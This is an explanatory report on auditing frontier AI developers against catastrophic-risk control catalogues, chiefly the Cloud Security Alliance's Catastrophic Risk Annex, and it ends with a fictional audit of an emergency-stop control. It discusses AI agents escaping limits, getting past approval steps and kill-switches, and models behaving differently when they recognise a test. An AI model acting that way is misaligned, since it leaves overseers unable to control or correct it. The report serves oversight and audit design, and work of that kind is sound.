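# Pilot audits of frontier AI against catastrophic-risk control frameworks

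## What it means to audit an AI developer against a list of controls

An audit, such as the familiar audit of company accounts, is an independent check of evidence against stated criteria that ends in a written conclusion. Researchers, legislators and some AI companies now want audits of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, and particularly of the safeguards meant to keep these systems from contributing to mass casualties or damage on a similar scale. Illinois has already passed a law requiring large developers to undergo independent third-party audits from 1 January 2028, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a note on the statute by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

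A control is a technical or organisational safeguard against a harm, such as a lock on the servers that hold a model, a filter on its answers, or a rule that a named committee must sign off every release. Auditors can work from a control catalogue, which lists controls in a fixed structure and gives guidance on the evidence that shows each one is in place. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body for cloud security, maintains a catalogue for AI systems called the AI Controls Matrix (AICM). In 2026 it began to extend the AICM to catastrophic risks through a Catastrophic Risk Annex, with pilot audits planned for 2027. A pilot audit is a trial run, mainly to test whether the audit criteria and procedure work.

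### The parts of an audit

Suppose a developer claims that nobody can copy the weights of its best model (the numbers that encode what the model has learned) without two people's approval. To audit that claim, an outsider needs criteria to judge it against, evidence, and a way to state the result. The general rules for this come from accountancy. For audits of anything other than past financial accounts, the usual reference is *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), a standard from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). It assumes at least three parties: the company responsible for what is being examined, the auditor, and the intended users, who will rely on the report. The audit is done for those users, so a report that only the company wants to read is closer to consultancy, which the standard treats as a different service.

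An audit depends mostly on its criteria, which the IAASB says should be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. Criteria are reliable if different auditors who apply them in similar circumstances reach reasonably consistent results. "Access to the weights is appropriately restricted" would fail this test because two careful auditors could disagree about what "appropriately" means. "Two named employees, neither of whom made the request, approve each copy in a log" would be much more reliable, but it could still be incomplete if the company keeps backups that the rule does not cover. More precise criteria tend to be less complete, so anyone who drafts a catalogue for a new kind of risk has to compromise between the two.

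The auditor needs enough evidence, and the evidence must be of good enough quality. It will ordinarily be "persuasive rather than conclusive", in the IAASB's phrase. The auditor also asks the company to confirm in writing that it has handed over everything relevant that it knows of. This helps, but the auditor is again relying on the company's word.

The rules require an auditor to be both independent and competent, a combination that is scarce in frontier AI. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that people with the necessary expertise will probably have had contact with the companies during their careers.

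### Evaluations, red-teaming, certificates and self-assessment

Much of what people loosely call AI auditing is evaluation, which tests what a model can do or tends to do. Researchers give the model questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. An audit may use the results as one kind of evidence, but they have known weaknesses. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that it is very hard to make results generalise much beyond the specific settings of the test. Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and may then behave differently. Evaluators also have little time. SecureBio, which tests models for biological capabilities, disclosed that it had four business days with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, while the evaluators' own voluntary standard says that an independent evaluation often needs at least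 twenty. An auditor who receives SecureBio's results would want to know how long the testing lasted and whether anyone at OpenAI considered the results before deciding to release the model.

In red-teaming, testers act as attackers, try to break a model or its safeguards, and list the weaknesses they find. A long list is informative, but a short one may only mean that the testers ran out of time or ideas. Red-teaming also does not require criteria for deciding whether the developer passes or fails.

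A certificate states that an organisation or product conforms to a published standard, normally after an audit, and reduces the result to a mark that customers can recognise. AI developers already hold security certifications such as ISO and SOC 2 (SOC 2 is strictly an auditor's report rather than a certificate), according to Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*. But they found little evidence that outside assurance covered company-wide governance or compliance with the developers' own frontier safety frameworks, which set out how developers will manage severe risks.

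A developer that assesses itself can use the same criteria as an outside auditor and has better information, but it has a stake in the result. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes how safety teams come under pressure to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early so that a release can meet its date. An internal audit department reports to the board rather than to the managers it examines, which reduces the conflict of interest but does not remove it.

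Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" in a broader sense than the one above, to include measurements of the organisation. They use "verification" to mean checking whether a specific claim is true. In a frontier AI audit, as they define it, a third party with deep access to non-public information does both.

### The fire door: design and operating effectiveness

Suppose a building's plans call for a stairwell door that resists fire for an hour and closes by itself. An inspector reads the plans, checks the door's rating and position, and agrees that such a door would hold back smoke long enough for people to leave, so the design is effective. But on the third floor, the inspector finds the door wedged open because staff push trolleys through it all day. The control exists and the paperwork is in order, but the door would do nothing in a fire. A control can also fail the opposite way, as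 when a door closes properly every time but is made of plywood and would soon burn through.

Financial auditors make the same distinction. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the American standard for auditing a listed company's controls over financial reporting, they test a control's design effectiveness by checking whether it would meet its objective if competent people with the right authority operated it as prescribed. They test its operating effectiveness by checking whether it is operating as designed and whether the person who performs it has that authority and competence.

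The PCAOB also ranks testing methods by how much evidence they usually produce. From least to most, they are inquiry, observation, inspection of documents, and re-performance, in which the auditor carries out the control again. For the fire door, these would be asking the building manager, watching the door from the corridor, reading the maintenance log, and letting go of the door to see whether it latches. Inquiry alone is never enough to conclude that a control is effective. Tests spread over a longer period give more evidence than tests over a short one, and a single lapse does not necessarily mean that a control is ineffective. It generally takes less evidence to conclude that a control is not working than to conclude that it is.

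Some of this applies easily to AI developers. The two-person rule for copying weights leaves a log, and an auditor can sample six months of it. But some of the safeguards that matter most against a catastrophe may never have been used in a real emergency, so they have no track record to sample. For those, the auditor can examine only the design and perhaps the results of drills.

### Four conclusions and two strengths of assurance

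The auditor ends with one of four conclusions. An unqualified conclusion (the IAASB calls it "unmodified") means that the claim is correct in all material respects. A qualified conclusion means that the claim is correct except for a specific matter, which the report must describe. In an adverse conclusion, the auditor states that the claim is wrong. A disclaimer means that the auditor could not obtain enough evidence and therefore expresses no conclusion.

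The choice between a qualified conclusion, an adverse conclusion and a disclaimer depends on whether the auditor found the claim materially wrong or was unable to find out, and on whether the problem is confined to one part of the subject or runs throughout. If the auditor finds one wedged door in an otherwise sound building, the conclusion is qualified; if there are wedges on every floor, it is adverse. If the landlord refuses to unlock one storeroom, the conclusion is again qualified; if the landlord refuses to unlock most of the building, the auditor issues a disclaimer. A disclaimer may be the only honest conclusion for a developer that withholds records on grounds of secrecy. It leaves the public knowing very little, though readers often take it for a mild result.

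An auditor can also give one of two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and states a positive opinion: "In our opinion, the entity has complied, in all material respects, with XYZ law". For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, perhaps relying on interviews and testing few controls or none, and reports only that nothing has come to light to suggest the claim is wrong. The two conclusions can look alike on a company's website, so the IAASB requires auditors to state in a limited-assurance report that the assurance is substantially lower. Neither level provides certainty. Brundage and colleagues have proposed a separate scale, the AI Assurance Levels, for how strong a conclusion an audit of an AI company can support.

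### Catastrophic risk, and the thresholds that stand in for it

In frontier AI, "catastrophic risk" usually refers to a short list of dangers. Gomez and colleagues give three technical domains, following the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; advanced cyber capabilities; and advanced autonomous behaviour by the AI.

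Legislators have added numerical thresholds to the definition of catastrophic risk. *California SB 53 September 2025*, the text of the Californian act in the AGORA archive of AI legislation, defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level assistance with one of the weapons above, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft with no meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Information that anyone could find in substantially similar form elsewhere does not count. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* uses the same two figures. They are less settled than this agreement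 suggests, because an earlier draft of the Californian bill set the threshold at 100 people, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The science of AI gives no reason to choose 50 over 100, and both are far below what the word "catastrophe" suggests to most people.

An auditor cannot observe a catastrophic risk directly, since the incident in question has presumably never happened. Developers therefore use capability thresholds, which are levels of model capability at which a developer or a rule requires stronger safeguards. One example is the point at which a model could give real help to someone with basic training who wants to make a biological weapon. The developer evaluates each new model and, if it decides the model has reached a threshold, must add protections before releasing it or, in some cases, before its own staff use it widely. Californian law requires large developers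 to publish how they define and assess such thresholds, but leaves the definitions to them. The text of the act in AGORA gives a number for the harm but not for the capability. An auditor can check whether a company followed its own procedure for judging a threshold. It is much harder to judge whether the threshold is set at the right level, and cases such as GPT-6 Astra have made that question pressing.

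### Model, system or company

"Auditing a model" may mean auditing the model itself, the deployed system around it, or the company that runs both. Gomez and colleagues sort audits for frontier developers into roughly these three layers. They wrote for internal auditors, but the layers serve an outside auditor equally well. The last column of the table gives their judgement of how quickly a finding goes out of date, which is based on reasoning rather than measurement.

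| Object of the audit | Typical controls and checks | How fast findings age |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Dangerous-capability tests, training to refuse harmful requests, classifiers that block harmful outputs | Fast |
| Deployed system | Access controls, logging, usage monitoring, protection of weights, incident response | Moderately |
| Company | Board oversight, safety committees, release gates, escalation, powers to override a decision | Slowly |

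Audit work on the model gives the most direct view of dangerous capabilities, but it costs the most and goes out of date the fastest, because people keep finding new ways around refusals and filters. It also does not cover some dangers. Gomez and colleagues note that model-level controls do not protect against theft of the weights. A thief who has the weights can run the model without the developer's monitoring.

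Most controls apply to the system and the company. The Californian act, for example, requires a large developer's published framework to cover ten subjects, and no test of a model could settle at least six of them: whether the company draws on recognised standards, reviews its safeguards before deciding to deploy, keeps the framework up to date, secures unreleased weights, responds to serious incidents, and has internal governance to ensure all this happens. Brundage and colleagues argue on similar grounds that auditors should assess the whole organisation. They warn of "abstraction errors", where an assessor examines one component in isolation and treats the result as a verdict on the whole. An audit tied to public releases would also miss harm from a model that the company only uses internally.

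The case for looking at the company is strong, but governance controls are the easiest to document and therefore the easiest to satisfy on paper. A safety committee with a charter, minutes and a quorum may still approve everything put to it. Confirming that the committee exists tests very little. To find out whether it can stop a release, an auditor must look for occasions when it did, or nearly did.

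### What a pilot puts to the test

An ordinary audit checks whether a company meets a given set of criteria. Under the IAASB's rules, the auditor must be satisfied that the criteria are suitable before accepting the work. An auditor who finds during the work that they are unsuitable must consider withdrawing, and may not give an unqualified conclusion if they continue. A new catalogue of controls for catastrophic risks has no track record to show that it is suitable, so a pilot audit is mainly a test of the catalogue and secondarily an assessment of the company.

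A pilot can test reliability directly by giving two teams the same control and the same records and seeing whether they agree. If they disagree, the first thing to check is the wording of the control. A pilot can also show whether companies keep the evidence the catalogue requires, whether they can share it without exposing secrets, and how many days of work each control takes. Brundage and colleagues call for immediate investment in pilots and research so that auditing can keep pace with the technology.

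This order of priorities changes how to read the results. If a pilot auditor marks a control as missing, the developer may lack the safeguard. It may also achieve the same end by another route, which the PCAOB tells auditors of smaller companies to expect and to assess on its merits. Or the control may make no sense for a company that trains its own models. Until someone works out which explanation applies, the finding may reflect the catalogue as much as the developer. A pass needs the same care, because the control may be so loose that every company satisfies it. If only some of the criteria prove sound, the IAASB allows an audit against those alone, and the report may then need to make clear that it does not cover the rest.

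## The Cloud Security Alliance's Catastrophic Risk Annex and its planned pilot audits

The Annex will extend the AICM, a catalogue of controls that companies already use, so it will share some of the AICM's strengths and weaknesses. The Cloud Security Alliance built the AICM by adding AI controls to its earlier Cloud Controls Matrix, which covers cloud security.

### The AI Controls Matrix

The first version, released in July 2025, had 243 control objectives in 18 domains (Catteddu, 2025, *Introducing the CSA AI Controls Matrix*). A control objective is a short requirement, for instance that a company define and run a process for managing its audits. The domains range from familiar subjects, such as identity and access management, to newer ones, such as model security. The matrix labels each objective by whether it is specific to AI, who is responsible for it, which layer of the technology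 it belongs to, when in a system's life it applies, and which of nine threats it addresses.

The nine threats are model manipulation, data poisoning, disclosure of sensitive data, model theft, service failures, insecure supply chains, insecure apps and plugins, denial of service, and loss of governance or compliance. Nearly all of them are threats to the AI system or to a company that depends on it, whereas catastrophic risk mostly concerns harm that the system, or somebody using it, does to everyone else. Model theft is the clearest overlap, since a thief could use stolen weights to cause harm on a large scale.

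Five kinds of organisation divide the duties. Model providers develop and distribute models, cloud service providers supply the infrastructure, orchestrated service providers run the services that link models to applications, application providers build the products, and AI customers use them. This division helps because several companies often share responsibility for a single AI system, as Virtualization Review noted in *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework*. For example, the cloud provider locks the data centre, and the model provider trains the model to refuse dangerous requests.

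The current version, 1.1, followed in mid-2026. According to *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026), it has 247 control objectives, still in 18 domains. It comes with a 320-question questionnaire and guidelines for implementing and auditing the controls. The model security domain has 13 controls, which cover topics such as protecting model weights and attacks that hide instructions in a model's input.

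Much of the rest is ordinary company security. Bregkou compared the AICM with AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents (systems that take actions to complete tasks, often using other software). She found 97 controls, nearly two fifths of the AICM, on subjects such as physical security, personnel and business continuity that AIUC-1 deliberately leaves to general security standards. Some of these matter a great deal for preventing a catastrophe, since a bribed employee can steal a model's weights. Others, such as those on interoperability between cloud services, probably matter very little.

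Bregkou also compared the AICM with government frameworks. Of its 247 controls, 85 have no counterpart in the EU AI Act and 110 have none in the AI risk guidance of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). She reasonably takes this as a sign that the AICM supplies practical detail that the frameworks leave out. But she does not count the requirements in the Act or the NIST guidance that have no matching control in the AICM. That number would be more useful to anyone extending the catalogue to new dangers. Catteddu promised in 2025 that the Alliance would add such reverse comparisons.

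The Alliance's *AICM v1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Cloud Service Providers (CSP)* are quite general in places. For the control on managing audits, the Alliance tells the auditor to "Examine policy related to the establishment and conduct of audits" and then to determine whether audit programmes exist. Reviewing documents may be enough for this control, which consists largely of documents. For an emergency shutdown, the same approach would show that the company has a shutdown policy, but not whether the shutdown works.

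### STAR for AI, the existing assurance scheme

Companies show that they meet the AICM through STAR for AI, a scheme that the Cloud Security Alliance (2025) launched in October 2025 and modeled on its older scheme for cloud services. At Level 1, a company answers the AICM questionnaire about itself and posts the answers in a public registry without an outside check. It can also submit its answers to Valid-AI-ted, an AI-driven service that scores them for completeness, clarity and maturity of governance and awards a badge for a passing score.

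Level 2 involves outside auditors, but their role was limited at first. When the Cloud Security Alliance (2025) opened Level 2 on 20 November 2025, with Microsoft and Zendesk as the first companies to achieve it, a company needed a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. It also had to complete the AICM questionnaire and submit its answers to Valid-AI-ted. The Alliance called this an "initial version" in *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2*. The certifier examined the company's management system, while software scored the company's written answers about individual controls and could not check whether those controls were followed in practice.

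The scheme has since grown, and the Alliance's *Security, Trust, Assurance & Risk (STAR) Program* now lists four routes to Level 2: ISO/IEC 42001, the information-security standard ISO/IEC 27001, the two together, or a SOC 2 report. Each still requires a scored questionnaire. The Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* describes Level 2 as an independent assessment and says the ISO/IEC 42001 route shows that the additional AICM controls are "implemented and assessed". Outside auditors may therefore do more of the checking than they did in 2025, although this wording does not specify how deeply they test each control.

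At least one frontier developer, Anthropic, had posted its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in the registry by the time of the Alliance's October 2025 launch. The certificate does not specifically address catastrophic risk, and posting it did not by itself earn Level 2. Posting it does suggest that a leading AI company sees some value in the registry, which might help the Alliance recruit companies for pilot audits.

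### What the Annex is meant to add

The Alliance announced the Annex in April 2026 through the CSAI Foundation, a non-profit it had launched for AI security and safety. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation that funds AI safety work, supports the project, according to the Alliance's *CSAI Foundation Announces Key Milestones to Secure the Agentic Control Plane*. Under the plan in *The Catastrophic Risk Annex* (2026), the Alliance will identify the AICM controls that bear most on catastrophic risk, write new ones where there are critical gaps, and define how to test each control and what evidence an independent assessor needs.

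The scenarios in the April announcements mainly concern AI that acts outside its limits. They are loss of human oversight, uncontrolled behaviour by AI systems, and other large-scale and irreversible harm to society. Neither announcement mentions biological or chemical weapons, although the Californian definition of catastrophic risk covers AI assistance with them. The Alliance planned a fuller catalogue of scenarios for the first phase of the work, and that catalogue may cover these weapons. If it does not, a developer could pass every control in the Annex without being examined for one of the main risks.

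The Alliance gave three example families of new controls: autonomy limits, tool governance and containment. It did not define them, but judging by their names, autonomy limits would restrict what an agent may do without a person's approval. Tool governance would restrict the software and accounts the agent can use, and containment would keep a misbehaving agent from affecting anything outside a closed environment. The evidence would include logs from the running system, red-teaming results and incident drills. Gathering this evidence is more demanding than reading a policy, and the drills would help test safeguards that have no track record.

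The Alliance's examples of tests still need a lot of drafting. One is to verify that human approval steps "cannot be bypassed". No auditor can verify that, because a team that fails to bypass a step may have run out of time. An auditable version would state who tries to bypass the step, what they know about the system, how long they have, and how many unapproved actions count as a failure. Another example is to show that kill-switches and rollback mechanisms (which return a system to an earlier state) work "under pressure", but two auditors could easily disagree about how much pressure is enough. The next section covers an emergency stop in detail.

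A third example is checking that monitoring would detect "emergent behavior". The phrase usually means behaviour that nobody designed or expected, so the auditor has to decide what to look for before knowing what it looks like. Auditors could plant a known type of misbehaviour and test whether the monitors detect it, but they would then have to argue that the result applies to other types.

### Who writes the controls

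Catteddu, the Alliance's chief technology officer, and John Yeoh, its chief scientific officer, lead the project. They work with a group of experts in AI safety, cybersecurity and national security, according to the Alliance's project page, *Catastrophic Risk Annex*, which does not name the members. Qualified experts and members of the foundation's Executive Advisory Committee can join. The mix of fields makes sense because security professionals know how to write requirements that an auditor can check, while AI safety researchers are more likely to know how a model might get round them.

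The AI Resilience Center of Excellence is also a "stakeholder" in the project. The foundation launched the center in August 2026 with Rubrik, which sells data protection and recovery products. Rubrik is also a member of the foundation, as are the security companies Qualys and Zscaler, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *CSAI Foundation*. A company that sells recovery software has a commercial interest in a catalogue that requires it, though industry bodies commonly write standards with help from vendors, who often know the technology best. The Alliance describes the research as independent and non-commercial. Readers could judge this more easily if the Alliance published the names and employers of the people who draft each control.

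### Three versions of the timetable

The Alliance's three descriptions of the schedule do not quite match. The April announcement is the most detailed. At the end of July 2026, the project page gave broader dates. The press release that presented the Annex again on 5 August gives no dates (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026).

| Stage | April announcement | Project page | August release |
|---|---|---|---|
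| Writing the controls | June to September 2026 | 2026 to 2027 | First phase, undated |
| Working out how to test them | October to December 2026 | No separate stage | No separate stage |
| Pilots | January to June 2027, with AI labs, enterprises and cloud providers | 2027, with "real organizations" | Third phase, undated, with "real organizations" |
| Final stage | July to December 2027: public registry entries, comparison between organisations, a report on the state of controls | December 2027: a published and validated Annex | None listed after the pilots |

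The most important change is to the schedule for writing the controls. In April the Alliance planned to finish the control language by September 2026 and spend the following three months on test protocols, so the pilots would start with a complete catalogue. According to the project page, writing will continue into 2027, the year of the pilots, and the Alliance will refine the controls in response to the findings. The page may simply describe the same plan more briefly. If the plan has changed, the change has some merit, because a pilot is of little use if nobody can act on its results. But a company that takes part in February and one that takes part in October may then be assessed against different versions of the controls, in which case their results would not be directly comparable.

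The Alliance's final goal is also more cautious in the later descriptions, where it plans to publish a tested Annex. In April, it planned to follow the pilots with public registry entries and comparisons between organisations. That would have given auditors at most six months to turn a trial of the catalogue into a public record of who meets it. Neither the project page nor the August release mentions registry entries, but the Alliance has not said that it dropped that plan.

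A smaller discrepancy concerns the expert group. The project page describes the group as already "at work" and dates its first meeting to June, but the Alliance wrote in the August release that the group "will convene" in the second phase, after a first phase spent developing the controls. It is therefore hard to tell how far the drafting had got by the end of the summer.

The April announcement contained no specific control text, as Virtualization Review observed in *CSAI Foundation Expands Agentic AI Security Push* (2026). As of early December 2026, the Alliance does not appear to have published a final set of controls or named any pilot participants, though its project page invites organisations to express interest.

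### Earlier and parallel adaptations of security frameworks

The idea of a control catalogue for frontier AI predates the AICM. Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) recommended one in *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, written that October for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Their model was NIST SP 800-53, an American catalogue of about 1,000 cybersecurity controls in 20 families. AI had no equivalent, and they suggested that NIST or an industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum write one.

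Ee and colleagues saw the catalogue as one part of a larger system. They borrowed the principle of defence in depth from nuclear safety, which means not relying on any single layer of protection, and proposed three approaches to examining a developer's safeguards. A functional approach lists the activities an organisation must carry out, and a catalogue adds detail to that list. A lifecycle approach asks what must happen at each stage of development, and a threat-based approach starts from what attackers do. They warned that a functional approach can make it hard to set priorities or to tell whether the activities cover the threats. The warning applies to the AICM, because a developer could have all 247 controls in place and still be unprotected against some path to disaster.

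Ee and colleagues also distinguished attacks on a model from attacks that use a model against the outside world. Existing security databases mainly covered the first kind, and they wanted a second collection for the other. They thought its owners should strongly consider limiting public access, because it might help attackers. The Alliance may face the same choice with its catalogue of scenarios. Auditors work best with criteria that the public can read, but a detailed account of how a catastrophe might unfold, and of the evidence that would reveal each missing safeguard, could help people who want to cause harm.

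American agencies have since made a different adaptation. On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents while training or evaluating highly capable AI agents. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the agencies started from existing government guidance on cybersecurity incidents but changed the central definition. A computer system or its information is the target of an ordinary cybersecurity incident, whereas the AI system is the source of the new kind: an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set. If an attacker tricks the agent into doing so, the agencies count the action as instructed and treat it separately.

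The practices are often familiar. The agencies advise operators to give agents only the access they need, route network traffic through a monitored gateway, and plant decoys that reveal when an agent has gone out of bounds. Before restarting an agent after an incident, operators should check that the monitors, logs and shutdown mechanisms work, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The agencies also recommend independent external auditors. Unlike ordinary security advice, the practices tell operators to expect their own agents to find and exploit mistakes frequently. There are only ten practices, compared with 247 controls, and an auditor would need to turn them into more specific criteria. But they already address the threat from the AI itself more specifically than anything in the Alliance's announcements.

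### Does a security catalogue fit catastrophic risk?

The main objection to the Annex is that its parent catalogue grew out of company security, where losses are usually limited and a company can learn from them. A bank that loses customer data pays compensation, fixes the fault and carries on. Auditors in such cases can accept a few lapses in a control that mostly works, but one lapse may be too many in a control meant to prevent a catastrophe.

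Suppose an auditor randomly picks 60 requests to copy a model's weights and finds that two people properly approved every one. If the rule failed 5% of the time, a sample of 60 would still come out clean about once in 20 attempts, because 0.95 multiplied by itself 60 times is about 0.05. The auditor can therefore conclude, with about 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below 5%. To say the same about a failure rate of one in a thousand, the auditor would need around 3,000 clean cases. Many companies would accept a 5% failure rate for expense claims, but nobody should accept it for the weights of a dangerous model. The calculation also assumes that lapses occur at random, whereas a thief, or an AI agent trying to get round its limits, will look for the cases where the control fails.

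Company security relies heavily on detecting a problem and recovering from it, which is also less valuable when the harm is irreversible. Rollback can restore an AI system to yesterday's state, but it cannot recall weights that somebody has already copied or instructions for a weapon that somebody has already read. The Annex would need to put more emphasis on controls that act before the harm, whereas the Alliance stresses kill-switches and rollback, which tend to act after it.

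The Alliance accepts much of this. It argues that the Annex is needed because many existing controls are too abstract to validate, too static to capture what a system does while it runs, and too narrow for failures that spread from one system to another. It proposes testing safeguards under attack and in drills. Although this doesn't establish how low the remaining risk is, it addresses part of the sampling problem, because an attacker working for the auditor also looks for weak points, and one successful bypass is informative however many routine approvals went smoothly.

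Starting from ordinary security also makes sense because an AI agent that escapes its limits will probably do so through a mundane weakness, such as a password left in a file or a badly configured network. The American agencies evidently thought so, since much of their advice would be normal in any well-run data centre. The AICM, which companies and auditors have some experience with, already covers many of these weaknesses. A new catalogue written only for catastrophes might well leave them out.

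An audit framework can also treat some losses as more serious than others. India's computer emergency response agency, CERT-In, published guidelines for AI security audits in November 2026 that sort systems into four tiers of risk. According to Legal 500's *CERT-In's AI Security Auditing Guidelines* (2026), auditors score eight factors, including the severity of possible harm, the system's autonomy, and whether its effects are reversible. A system that nobody can reliably stop or roll back can move into a higher tier whatever its total score, and existing safeguards do not automatically justify a lower one. Systems in higher tiers undergo more intensive checks. The Alliance could similarly require stronger evidence for controls that guard against irreversible harm. The CERT-In tiers are still fairly crude, because they rank systems relative to each other and do not define how much risk is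 acceptable.

The objection is harder to answer when a developer uses a model internally. The Alliance designed STAR for AI for organisations that build, deploy or embed AI in services they offer. Customers are the main readers of its registry, and a model used only by the developer's own staff has no outside customers. Dividing duties among five roles is also much less useful, because the developer may be model provider, application provider and customer at once, leaving no other company with a reason to question its work. Parts of the AICM do apply before release, since its lifecycle labels include development and evaluation. But the Alliance has said that the Annex will focus on what can be tested "in production", which normally means systems already in use. Read strictly, that excludes models still in training or under evaluation, which the American agencies put first in October.

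The pilots could settle much of this if at least one covered an unreleased model at a frontier developer. The auditors would learn whether the controls make sense for a model with no customers, and whether the developer would show outsiders the logs. The April plan listed AI labs among the participants, but later descriptions mention only real systems and organisations. A company that buys its models from someone else would be much easier to recruit, but a pilot there could not show whether the Annex works at the companies that make the most capable models.

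## Testing one control: an emergency stop worked through

The Cloud Security Alliance wants auditors to test kill-switches, among other safeguards, under the Annex. A kill-switch makes a good worked example because its purpose is easy to state and an auditor can try it out. The control used here, a "hard stop", requires a developer to be able to halt all operations within sixty seconds, on the authority of "two authorized personnel operating independently". This wording comes from an early draft and is not part of any final Annex. The developer, its systems and all the test results are fictional.

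Most of the audit procedures in this example come from the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), which cover companies that develop and train models. The Alliance expects auditors to adapt the guidelines, and this example combines procedures for several controls, including incident drills, unauthorised changes and sandboxing (running AI tools in an isolated environment). For sandboxing, the auditor interviews the people responsible, obtains a full list of the relevant systems and checks that it is complete, inspects evidence for a sample, and then evaluates and reports. Before taking any of these steps, an auditor testing a hard stop has to decide what the control means.

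### What the wording requires

"Two authorized personnel operating independently" could mean that either person can stop the system alone, or that both must act after each has made a separate decision. If one person is enough, the stop still works when the other is asleep, but a single mistaken or malicious employee can shut down the service. If both must act, the stop fails whenever one of them cannot be reached.

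Suppose each person responds in time to 95% of emergency calls, independently of the other. If either can stop the system alone, the stop fails only when both miss the call, which happens 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time. If both must act, the stop fails when either misses the call, which happens 1 − 0.95 × 0.95, or about 9.8%, of the time. Two auditors could therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same staff rota if they assume different rules about who must act.

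The drafters probably meant that both must act, since "two" is an odd way to write "either of two". For an emergency stop, letting either one act alone seems safer only if a needless shutdown does much less harm than a missed one, which may not be true of a model that hospitals rely on.

The sixty-second limit needs a defined start and end. The clock could start when a monitor raises an alarm, when someone decides to act, or when that person gives the order to stop. It could end when the system accepts the order or when the last computation finishes. "All operations" might cover only the model's answers to customers, or it might also include its training, its internal use and tasks that agents have started on other companies' computers.

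In this example, the auditor and the developer agree on a more precise version of the control before testing. Under this version, either of two named people can order the stop alone, at any hour. Within sixty seconds of the order, no computer in scope is running the model and no agent built on it can take another action. Nothing restarts without separate approval. The auditor should print this version in the report, since readers will otherwise assume a version of their own. In a pilot, the auditor should also tell the Alliance that the control needed rewriting, because that is a finding about the catalogue.

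### Which copies have to stop

The developer gives the auditor a list of 40 deployments (places where its most capable model runs). Before sampling from it, the auditor needs to check that it is complete. The Cloud Security Alliance's procedure for unauthorised changes requires auditors to obtain the complete population of models, including those in development and fine-tuned variants (versions with extra training for a particular purpose), and check it against other records, such as the model registry, training pipelines and deployment logs. For sandboxing, auditors also compare the developer's inventory with its architecture diagrams and its public announcements of what its models can do.

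To find deployments missing from the list, the auditor has to start from the logs and check whether each running copy is on the list. Starting from the list and looking for its entries in the logs would only confirm that the listed deployments exist. Here the logs contain 43 deployments, and the list omits three of them: an experimental version that a research team trained, a copy in an evaluation environment, and a deployment at a cloud partner that someone set up for a customer trial and forgot.

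No sample from the developer's list, however large, could have found these three. Even with a complete list, a small sample could easily miss them. If three of 43 deployments have no working stop and the auditor picks ten at random, the sample misses all three about 44% of the time. The Alliance's sandboxing procedure has auditors sort components by risk before sampling, which helps if the dangerous ones are easy to recognise. But with only 43 deployments, the auditor may as well check that every one is connected to the stop, and save sampling for slower work such as drills.

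The developer also produces the logs, so they could be incomplete too. An auditor could compare the computing time cloud providers billed to the developer with the time the 43 deployments used. A large unexplained difference would suggest that something else is running.

### Design, interviews and past drills

The auditor next examines the design by tracing the stop order from the person who issues it through to each deployment. The stop should not depend on the model's cooperation, and only authorized people should be able to use it. The Cloud Security Alliance tells auditors to check access lists against identity systems and login records, and to review the scripts that generate the lists. It also calls for account inventories that distinguish human users from software and AI agents. For a hard stop, an auditor would use such an inventory to confirm that the two "personnel" are both human.

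The stop may also conflict with the AICM's own controls for business continuity. Auditors checking those controls look for spare equipment in separate locations and for monitoring that switches to it when something fails. This setup may treat a deliberate halt as a failure and restart the model elsewhere. To work, the stop order has to cover the backup systems and override automatic restarts.

Some systems may be exempt from the rule. In the last part of the Alliance's procedure for policy exceptions, auditors check the paperwork for a sample of approved exceptions. They also sample recent departures from policy to check that someone requested and approved an exception for each. In this example, the evaluation environment's waiver from the hard stop expired eight months ago.

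The auditor interviews the two named people separately, asking when they would use the stop, whether they have ever considered using it, and whose permission they would want first. One of them says she would call the head of engineering. The written procedure does not require this call, which could easily take more than a minute. The call would not make the developer fail the test, because the agreed clock starts only when she gives the order. This is a good reason to report the delay separately, and perhaps to reconsider when the clock should start.

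Under PCAOB rules, interviews alone are never enough, so the auditor also examines past drills. For incident exercises, the Alliance asks auditors to look for records of the objectives, what happened, the gaps found and the follow-up. For continuity exercises, auditors also confirm who ran the test and whether it succeeded. The developer provides reports on 12 drills from the past three years, all successful.

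These records also need a completeness check. The stop's logs show 14 activations, two more than the 12 drill reports. One of the two was an accident. The other was a drill that staff abandoned when several deployments kept running, and nobody wrote it up. The stop therefore worked in 12 of 13 drills. The omission may be innocent, since people tend to write reports on exercises they finish, but a record that leaves out failures can't be used to estimate how often the stop fails.

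### Observing new drills

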